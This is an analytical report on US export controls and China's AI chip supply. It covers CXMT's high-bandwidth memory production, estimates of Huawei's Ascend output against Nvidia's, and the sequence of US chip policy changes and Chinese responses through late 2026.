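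CSIS says foreign toolmakers found CXMT's orders too attractive to turn down. DIGITIMES, citing sources in China's supply chain, reported that Japan played a crucial role in keeping CXMT off the list. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* cites a similar report in the South China Morning Post. Neither government has confirmed this, but Japan had a clear motive, since some Japanese toolmakers get more than a fifth of their revenue from China. CSIS adds that Japan may have told Washington it would keep licensing sales to CXMT whatever the US did, in which case a listing would mainly have moved orders from American firms to Japanese ones.

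Rhodium Group offers a more charitable explanation, that BIS was relying on its new restrictions on tools to hold CXMT back without a listing.

By 2025, CXMT was off the list for a different reason. A committee of US government departments approved adding it that year, but the Commerce Department did not publish the decision because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). More than 100 other companies were also waiting to be added. When Commerce resumed additions in November 2026, it listed Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting AI chips to China, and six affiliates, but not CXMT.

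The Pentagon has its own list of companies that it links to China's military, but the list does not ban exports. CXMT has been on it since January 2025 and is suing to be removed, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026).

Putting CXMT on the Entity List now would still cover some American equipment and parts that the existing rules leave out. It would have had more effect in early 2024, when CXMT was reportedly starting to buy its HBM tools, because, as CSIS notes, the US can't take back machines CXMT already owns.

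### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Rhodium Group wrote in 2024 that US controls had so far accelerated China's drive to make its own chips. This argument is most convincing for HBM, because the ban shields CXMT from the competition that makes customers' approval hard to win. Wang and colleagues think Chinese chip designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it. Since they mostly can't, CXMT can sell them slower, more expensive stacks and use the production runs to improve its yield.

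Money is no longer a problem for CXMT either. It has patient state investors, the proceeds of its stock market listing and profits from a boom. Alibaba, one of its largest customers, owns nearly 4% of the company.

Chinese toolmakers have gained customers in the same way. Their share of China's market for chipmaking tools rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to the brokerage Bernstein. AMEC received record orders in the first nine months of 2026, about 60% of them from memory makers. Even the prospect of a rule can have this effect. CSIS notes that CXMT began buying HBM tools shortly after American commentators suggested that such tools might be restricted next.

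China was trying to make its own memory long before the US controls. Hefei was funding CXMT six years before the first major restrictions in October 2022, and it kept doing so through years of losses. CXMT's boom profits came from a worldwide shortage of ordinary DRAM, not from the controls. Ordinary DRAM and phone memory together provided about 99% of its revenue in 2025.

CXMT has eager customers and plenty of cash, but controls on tools have also made it harder to use these advantages, and most of its HBM fails. Khawaja told The Korea Times that Chinese toolmakers face patent barriers, long validation periods and demanding reliability standards. China's drive for self-sufficiency may also be slowing HBM production, since TrendForce says that requirements to use domestic suppliers have caused delays.

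Much of this disagreement comes from treating two controls as one. The ban on HBM sales increases demand for CXMT's memory, while the restrictions on tools limit how much CXMT can make. Banning HBM sales while still allowing tool sales therefore gives CXMT more customers and lets it expand production to supply them. CSIS criticised the December 2024 package on roughly these grounds, because it cut China off from foreign HBM but left CXMT free to buy a wide range of equipment.

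CXMT's record so far does not show that the HBM ban sped up its progress. CXMT made HBM2 early, but before the ban. Its HBM3 was delayed afterwards, and its early HBM3E performs like HBM3. There is a better case that US restrictions sped up Chinese toolmakers, but their rising market share alone can't prove it, because state support would have raised it anyway. A fairer test would compare how fast Chinese firms have gained market share in restricted and unrestricted types of tools.

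CXMT's yield in 2027 will help show whether it lacks practice or tools. If the yield climbs to 50% with roughly the same equipment, CXMT mostly needed practice, and purchases by the captive customers the ban created will have funded that practice. If it stays near 30% despite strong demand and ample money, missing tools are the likelier cause.

The number of wafers CXMT gives to HBM would be another test of the argument. As long as ordinary DRAM earns more than HBM, a company that cared only about profit would keep its HBM lines small. If CXMT goes ahead with 55,000 HBM wafers a month in 2027, government pressure is probably driving the decision. Relaxing the ban would help show whether Beijing would apply the same pressure if Chinese firms could buy HBM from Samsung, because CXMT's customers would be free to switch.

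## Huawei's AI chip output under the controls

Huawei needs CXMT's HBM more than any other customer does. It designs the Ascend series, China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, and the US ban stops it from legally importing HBM for the series. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together, those 1.5 million chips will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships that year.

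US controls restrict both the logic dies and the memory in Huawei's Ascend chips. Through 2025 Huawei relied heavily on foreign supplies of both. As those supplies run out, its output depends increasingly on what Chinese factories can make.

### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

The United States has barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020, but Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC anyway. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used a shell company, Sophgo, to buy about $500 million of TSMC wafers.

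An Ascend 910B contains one of these dies, and a 910C, the main model of 2025, contains two. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips needed a little over 2 million dies. If most of TSMC's dies worked, they could have supplied every Ascend chip shipped in both years, so the shipment figures are weak evidence of how many dies China could make itself.

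Huawei's Chinese supplier is SMIC. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. McGuire notes that the Ascend 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026, has less computing power than the 910C, which would make sense if Huawei had lost a better manufacturer. Epoch AI's compatible explanation is that Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950, probably to get an acceptable yield from SMIC.

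A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. At the illustrative density of 0.3 defects per square centimetre used earlier, about 11 of the larger dies would work, compared with 43 of the smaller ones.

SMIC has only DUV machines. Huawei uses SMIC's newest process, N+3, for the Ascend 950 and for a phone processor that Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* They measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than on TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV. N+3 is more expensive and harder to control because its finest wiring needs quadruple patterning, while N6 seems to need only double patterning. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights had identified N+3 as a refined 7-nanometre process made without EUV.

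Nvidia's Rubin uses a TSMC process with about twice that density. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach about 138 million transistors with its next process and 164 million with the one after, but each step would be slower and riskier than the last. TSMC's processes will also have improved by then, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density through 2030.

SMIC's capacity is harder to establish than its technology. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts the whole country's output at fewer than 20,000 wafers in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. The gap is probably too large to be explained by output running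 below capacity.

At the yields above, and with a fifth of chips lost in packaging, Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need about 13,000 wafers a month if SMIC made every die. China could easily supply that many on Patel and colleagues' figures, but on Nikkei's they would take up at least two-thirds of its advanced output and leave little for phones. Any remaining TSMC dies would reduce the number of wafers needed.

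SMIC's production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the logic wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. A slow line can still produce many chips once it is full, but new capacity takes longer to produce its first finished chips.

SMIC may not remain the only important Chinese producer. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, and Patel and colleagues say Huawei is building its own fabs. Sanctions on SMIC alone would then have less effect.

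### How memory became the limit

Patel and colleagues calculated in September 2025 that Huawei had enough logic capacity to make 1,175,000 Ascend chips that year instead of 805,000. On that estimate, the shortage of HBM cut its potential output by almost a third, despite its large stockpile. They expected a much bigger reduction in 2026, when Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM.

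The 5 million figure overstates what the ban prevented. To make 5 million chips with eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks each, Huawei would have needed 40 million stacks, or 640 million gigabytes. That is more than a third of the memory in the chips Nvidia will ship in 2026, at 288 gigabytes per chip. Even without a ban, Huawei would have struggled to buy so much during a worldwide shortage.

Prices support the view that memory is scarcer than logic. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and the 950DT has HBM. In March 2026 Huawei planned to charge about 50,000 yuan ($6,900) for a 950PR card, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). By September it was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices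 as memory shortage hits* (2026). The 950DT quote had risen 20 to 50% in two months because of the cost of HBM. The price of the 950PR may also have risen since March, but probably not fivefold.

The price increase also weakens one of Huawei's selling points, memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT would cost $20,000, which would match Nvidia's B300 on this measure. At the September price, the chip offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar.

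Eric Xu, who helps lead Huawei, said that the company's chip production capacity could not meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

### A forecast for 2026 and a later estimate

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They predicted that without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimate, made during 2026.

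| Source of memory | Patel and colleagues' forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000 to 300,000 (910C) | 240,000 (950DT) |
| Lower-bandwidth memory | None | 750,000 (950PR) |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | None | 430,000 (910C) |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | None | 80,000 (950DT) |
| Total | 250,000 to 300,000 | 1,500,000 |

The forecast was about right for chips with Chinese HBM, but Huawei's total looks likely to be at least five times higher. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed around slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models.

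The stockpile also lasted longer than expected. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million HBM stacks and assumes Huawei got 80% of them. It then subtracts the memory Huawei used in 300,000 910Bs (64 GB each) and 610,000 910Cs (128 GB each). If a fifth of chips fail in packaging, the remaining memory would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks HBM smuggled during 2025 let Huawei save part of the stockpile.

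The forecast's omission of smuggling matters less. Patel and colleagues stated it as a condition, and newly smuggled HBM accounts for only 80,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate. That number is very uncertain, and Epoch AI itself calls it speculative. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung products, treated their unusually high revenue as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted that revenue to gigabytes at an assumed $15 per gigabyte.

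Even the match on Chinese HBM is partly luck. A 950DT uses four stacks, half as many as a 910C, so 240,000 units of the 950DT need only about half the stacks that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make. Each 950DT also has less computing power than a 910C. The forecast for Chinese HBM was therefore too high, whether measured in stacks or computing power.

Epoch AI's figures are not a final count either, and its figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. Huawei did not plan to launch the 950DT until the fourth quarter, and Tom's Hardware wrote in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Some 950DTs seem to be in use, since *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has sped up its models on them. But even if Huawei finished none of the 240,000 by the end of the year, its total would still be 1.26 million,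 more than four times the forecast.

Other evidence fits a total of 1 to 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI notes that the Wall Street Journal reported a Huawei target of 1.5 million. Tsai forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million advanced AI chips in 2026 and that Huawei would have more than half the domestic market, which suggests at least about a million Huawei chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times report that Arámburo summarises. Dividing revenue by Epoch AI's chip counts gives an average of about $8,000 per chip in 2026, down from $9,400 in 2025. The lower average makes sense if half the 2026 chips are cheap 950PRs.

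In September 2025, Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including enough for 600,000 910Cs, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, which is below the higher estimates. Either Huawei has since expanded the plan or some of those estimates are wrong.

Estimates of past output vary even more. McGuire cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for all of China in 2025 and reports of 300,000 to 400,000 from people who knew Huawei's plans. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 is close to Patel and colleagues' 805,000, but it draws on their research, so the agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right.

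If the figure of about 800,000 for 2025 is right, Huawei's chip count will have grown by almost 90% in 2026, but its computing power by only about 50%, because the 950 is weaker than the 910C. Controls can reduce the quality of chips even as their number rises.

### From memory wafers to computing power

Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone by starting with the number of DRAM wafers that CXMT begins processing for HBM, then allowing for production time, yield and other customers. The table shows a simplified version of this calculation for 2026, using the 16 usable stacks per wafer worked out earlier for a 25% yield. Epoch AI's own figure may differ.

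| Step | Assumption | Result for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers finished as chips | CXMT reaches 30,000 a month at year's end; five-month lag | 90,000 wafers |
| Usable stacks | 16 per wafer | 1.44 million stacks |
| Huawei's share | 75% of CXMT's stacks, plus all of XMC's | 1.22 million stacks |
| Finished 950DTs | Four stacks each; 80% survive packaging | 245,000 chips |
| Computing power | About half an H100 each | 124,000 H100-equivalents |

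Timing affects the estimate most. Thirty thousand wafers a month would be 360,000 a year, but CXMT began 2026 at 5,000 a month and reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year. Chips finished in 2026 also come from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was processing far fewer. Epoch AI says that accounting for the ramp-up and the production delay together cuts its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. Without these adjustments, the estimate would imply that China could already make nearly a million chips a year with its own HBM.

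In Epoch AI's model, XMC, whose HBM output is still unconfirmed, adds a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

Finally, Epoch AI converts the chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The 950 can perform 1 quadrillion operations a second and the H100 1.98 quadrillion, so a 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no native 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, which gives about 0.8. All 1.5 million Ascend chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million.

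That is 3.8%, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. McGuire found a similar share with different assumptions. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, which McGuire considers very high, it would have only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power.

Peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful work. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance in practice, less than the 80% its rating implies. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. To compensate for weaker chips, Huawei connects more of them. Its new system links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. But data travelling between distant chips shares links with other traffic, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this slows the data down.

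### Why the gap narrows slowly

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, eight times as many as in 2026. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million, so Huawei's share would rise only from about 0.5% to 1%. Epoch AI attributes Nvidia's lead to differences in how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power its chips deliver per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
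|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The total is the product of the two parts, which in 2026 is about 197 (73 × 2.7). By 2028, CXMT will have greatly reduced the memory shortage, but Nvidia's chips will have improved so much faster than Huawei's that most of the benefit disappears. The HBM ban therefore has most of its effect in the next few years. After that, the restrictions on lithography, which keep SMIC from making denser dies, become more important.

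Some of the growing gap in computing power per gigabyte comes from how much memory each company chooses to put on a chip. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DTs of 2026 carry 96 gigabytes. The next chip, the Ascend 960, has twice the computing power but 288 gigabytes, so it has a third less computing power per gigabyte. Nvidia, meanwhile, may cut the memory on Rubin Ultra to about 256 gigabytes. Huawei could also put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more logic dies, and might need more than SMIC can make.

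Huawei has since brought the 960 forward. In September 2026, it announced that the training version would arrive three quarters early (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), which means the first quarter of 2027. This will give Huawei a better chip sooner, but not necessarily more total computing power. If HBM remains the limit, switching from 96-gigabyte 950DTs to 288-gigabyte 960s would reduce total computing power.

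Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on peak computing power. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output by bandwidth would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. The 2026 figure rises to about 5.6% if it counts all 1.5 million Huawei chips, including those with slower or foreign memory. Bandwidth is the better measure for tasks that mostly read memory, such as writing long answers, while peak computing power is better for much of model training.

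Smuggling could change these shares more than any likely improvement in CXMT's yield. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers in 2028. Huawei's output would then rise to 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI regards smuggling on that scale as implausible.

The forecast for Nvidia is also uncertain, because Rubin Ultra could be one to two times as fast as Rubin. But even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia's lead over Huawei stays above 20 times through 2028 if Huawei uses Chinese HBM.

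Epoch AI makes a rougher estimate for 2030, using optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. By the end of that year, Chinese companies would be starting 2 million DRAM wafers a month and using 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is only 12 to 18% of Nvidia's expected output for 2028, and Nvidia's output will probably have grown by 2030.

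This estimate relied on a guess about the Ascend 980, due in 2029. Epoch AI assumed the chip would reach 16 petaflops at 4-bit precision, which corresponds to 8 at 8-bit. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* now lists 28 petaflops at 4-bit and 7.2 at 8-bit. The new figures lower the 2030 estimate by a tenth, because H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, but they raise Huawei's useful output by three-quarters for models that run well at 4-bit. The listed memory capacity, 384 gigabytes, matches Epoch AI's assumption.

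Huawei plans to use a technique it calls LogicFolding from 2030, stacking logic dies to fit more transistors into a package without printing smaller features. It is starting with phone chips, which are much easier to stack. At a defect density that lets 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-layer phone stacks would work. At the same density, only about 1% of stacks made from two 800 mm² dies would work. Testing the dies before bonding them would avoid much of that loss, but a large stack would still be hard to cool and power. Nvidia expects to stack denser dies by 2028.

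### What slower memory can do

Sources disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR has. In BNN Bloomberg's report, people who spoke to Reuters described it as ordinary DDR, the type used in computers. Tom's Hardware and *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) call it HBM, as Huawei does. Epoch AI thinks it is probably close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The memory's bandwidth matters more than its name. It is 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the older 910C and two-fifths that of the 950DT.

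Whether this is a serious handicap depends on the task. The chip first processes the whole prompt together, a stage called prefill, so it can read each of the model's weights once and use it for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. The model then generates its answer, a stage called decoding, and the chip has to reread the weights for each new token.

The 950PR can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. If each weight takes up one byte and needs two operations per token, the chip must use each weight it reads for about 310 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. A prompt of a page or two provides enough tokens. In decoding, the chip would have to generate answers for more than 300 users at once, and also read a separate record of each conversation. The 950DT needs only about 125 tokens per weight because its memory is faster.

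Users would notice the difference in memory bandwidth most when a chip serves few people at a time. If each token required reading 80 gigabytes of weights, a 950PR could generate at most 20 tokens a second, a 950DT 50, and Nvidia's B300 100. Huawei therefore recommends the 950PR for prefill (processing the prompt) and keeps its scarce HBM for chips that do the decoding (generating the answer). An operator can combine the two, using the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decoding.

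Patel and colleagues were therefore right about the weakness of slower memory but wrong to conclude that it could not help Huawei. After successful tests, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR, partly because it works better with software written for Nvidia's chips, according to BNN Bloomberg. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is a harder case because, according to Patel and colleagues, most of its computing goes into generating the attempts, which is mainly decoding.

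Faster memory alone would not make Ascend chips good for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on earlier Ascend chips, which had HBM, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. As of December 2026, DeepSeek still used Nvidia chips to train its large models.

Memory supply would not stop Huawei from making many more 950PRs. Ahmad and Wagner's density figure for CXMT's ordinary DRAM implies very roughly 1,900 usable gigabytes per wafer. At that density, the memory for 750,000 950PRs would take about 50,000 wafers, less than 2% of what CXMT processes in a year. Memory for five million would take less than a tenth of CXMT's yearly wafers, but the chips would also need about 24,000 logic wafers a month at the yields assumed earlier. That is less than half of Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's capacity, but more than Nikkei's figure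 for all of China.

Five million 950PRs would equal about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output in 2026. A stricter ban on HBM would not prevent this, because the chips don't use imported HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's published plans that it would keep using slower memory after the 950, but Huawei has since announced a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027 that, judging by its name, may also use slower memory.

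### A share of Nvidia's output or a fixed amount

Most assessments of the controls compare Huawei with Nvidia. That makes sense if the United States wants its companies to have better models than China's, or to run many more copies of them. A ratio can also be turned into a rough delay. McGuire notes that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown by about 4.2 times a year since 2018. If that continues, and both sides put the same share of their chips into their largest run, then

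delay in years = ln(gap) / ln(4.2)

A 25-fold gap, which is about Nvidia's lead over Huawei's total output in 2026, amounts to a delay of 2.2 years, and a 100-fold gap amounts to 3.2 years. Quadrupling the gap through additional HBM restrictions would therefore add only one year, which China could offset by putting four times as large a share of its chips into a single run. These figures exclude Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent abroad, which would shorten the delay further.

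The ratio is a poor measure if the concern is that China, or anyone using its chips, could build a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Training such a model would take some fixed amount of computing, however much Nvidia sells. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 have about three times the computing power of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire described in December 2025 as the largest data centre in operation. They still have more than twice its power after allowing for the 910C's weaker performance in practice.

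Not all of those chips could go into one training run. Huawei sells them to many companies, which use most of them to serve customers, and half of them have slow memory. But a government that cared enough about one project could gather a large share of them and run the project for longer. A cluster with a quarter of the computing power can do the same training in four times the time, if the model fits and the chips keep working.

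Judged this way, the controls have gained less time than a 4% share suggests. Huawei's output of AI chips with Chinese HBM would grow eightfold between 2026 and 2028 while remaining around 1% of Nvidia's. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

The amount of computing needed to train a model with a dangerous ability is uncertain and may differ greatly between abilities. If it is far more than one country can supply without foreign chips, output equal to a small share of Nvidia's may be too little for years. If it is close to that of the largest training runs of 2025, Huawei probably already makes enough chips each year, and tighter controls could mainly affect how many models with that ability China can train and how widely it can use them.

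The choice of measure matters even more for a plan to slow AI everywhere. If Nvidia's output stopped growing, Huawei's share would rise even if its chips did not improve, and an annual output that looks negligible today could become the world's largest source of new computing power.

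## Changes in US and allied chip policy since 2025

Estimates of how far Huawei will lag behind Nvidia in 2028 depend on the United States keeping its controls in force until then. Since January 2025 the US government has changed its rules on AI chips about once every three months and has reversed several of those changes. Its restrictions on chipmaking machines and HBM have lasted much longer than its rules on finished chips.

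### The sequence of changes

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence to sell China the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits |
| May 2025 | BIS, the US export control agency, says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
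| July 2025 | The US tells Nvidia that it will grant licences for the H20 |
| 29 September 2025 | BIS's Affiliates Rule extends restrictions to foreign companies that listed companies at least half own |
| 9 October 2025 | China announces new export controls on rare earths |
| 10 November 2025 | The US suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year, in exchange for China suspending its new controls |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
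| 15 January 2026 | BIS issues a rule for H200 sales |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed H200s to China |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power |
| 3 December 2026 | Three chip bills get the last approval they need to join the annual defence bill |

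Eight of these entries are changes to US rules, not counting the second suspension or the president's announcement. They fall within 22 months, and the longest gap between them was ten months, from January to November 2026.

Some controls have survived all of this.

| Control | Start | Interruption | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Compliance due May 2025 | BIS dropped it that month | None |
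| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Ban on the H20 | April 2025 | Reversed in July 2025 | 3 months |
| Ban on chips of the H200's class | October 2022 | Relaxed in January 2026 | 3 years and 3 months |
| Ban on HBM sales | December 2024 | None | 2 years |
| Restrictions on chipmaking machines | October 2022 | None | 4 years |

The H20 ban lasted less than the roughly five months a fab needs to turn a new wafer into a finished chip. Neither it nor the Affiliates Rule lasted long enough to affect what China could make. The restrictions on chipmaking machines, however, have lasted longer than the 42 to 44 months that TSMC's first Arizona fab took from groundbreaking to volume production. The law firm Morrison Foerster also sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since 2022, despite the "fits and starts", in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule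 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

So the United States has kept the controls that take longest to work and reversed the more immediate ones. One likely reason is that allowing sales of finished chips lets a president offer China something immediately and get revenue in return. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. This arrangement, from August 2025, applied to the H20. For the H200, the government chose a 25% tariff, which it could collect because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

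However, the long-lived controls depend on the short-lived ones. Restricting machines reduces the number of chips China can make, but it reduces the number China has only if Chinese companies can't import chips instead.

### Rare earths and the Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule was meant to close a loophole in the Entity List that let legally separate subsidiaries of listed companies escape the licence requirement. Under the rule, BIS would treat a foreign company like its listed owners if together they held 50% or more of it. Stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies would be enough, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains.

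Ten days after the rule took effect, China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended the new restrictions and promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025). China had also asked for looser HBM rules during the 2025 talks, but the United States kept its HBM ban.

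The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 24 September that the United States and China would extend their trade truce by two months, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS did not publish the matching extension until the day the suspension would have expired. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS left the rule's text unchanged and did not consider the public comments on it. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect again on 10 January 2027.

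China's suspension of its rare-earth controls ends on the same day, while its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony runs until November 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. China could therefore threaten to resume the rare-earth controls in January and keep the other controls in reserve.

China's threats do not always work. On 17 November 2026 its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States went ahead with its rule on overseas data centres, and accused Washington of departing from what Trump and Xi had agreed (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The rule took effect two days later, on the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen. The ministry had not specified any countermeasure, whereas in 2025 it had announced restrictions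 before the United States gave way.

### What China bought when it could buy the H200

The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. The H20 has much less computing power than either. Allowing H200 sales was therefore a much larger concession than reversing the H20 ban.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity from them. China could receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers had received. An independent US laboratory had to test samples before shipment.

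Nvidia and AMD applied between December 2025 and May 2026 to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The companies probably asked to sell more than they expected to. Under the 50% limit, selling 3.4 million chips to China would have required shipping 6.8 million of the same products to American customers, more chips than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship worldwide in 2026.

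The approved chips had at least as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, since each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and each MI325X as more.

Very few H200s reached China at first. By May 2026 about ten companies had permission to buy them but none had received any, and in July Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). Nvidia blamed the delay on a review that lasted more than half a year.

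By autumn the main obstacle was Chinese import approval. Reuters reported on 6 November that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running them.

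Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, which includes the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even if all of it had paid for those chips, they would have cost only $4,000 each, far too low a price. Nvidia may have booked most of the sales in other quarters or not at all, or the Hong Kong figure, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high.

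Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list price. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Since buyers were paying record prices, it was the government that chose to refuse them.

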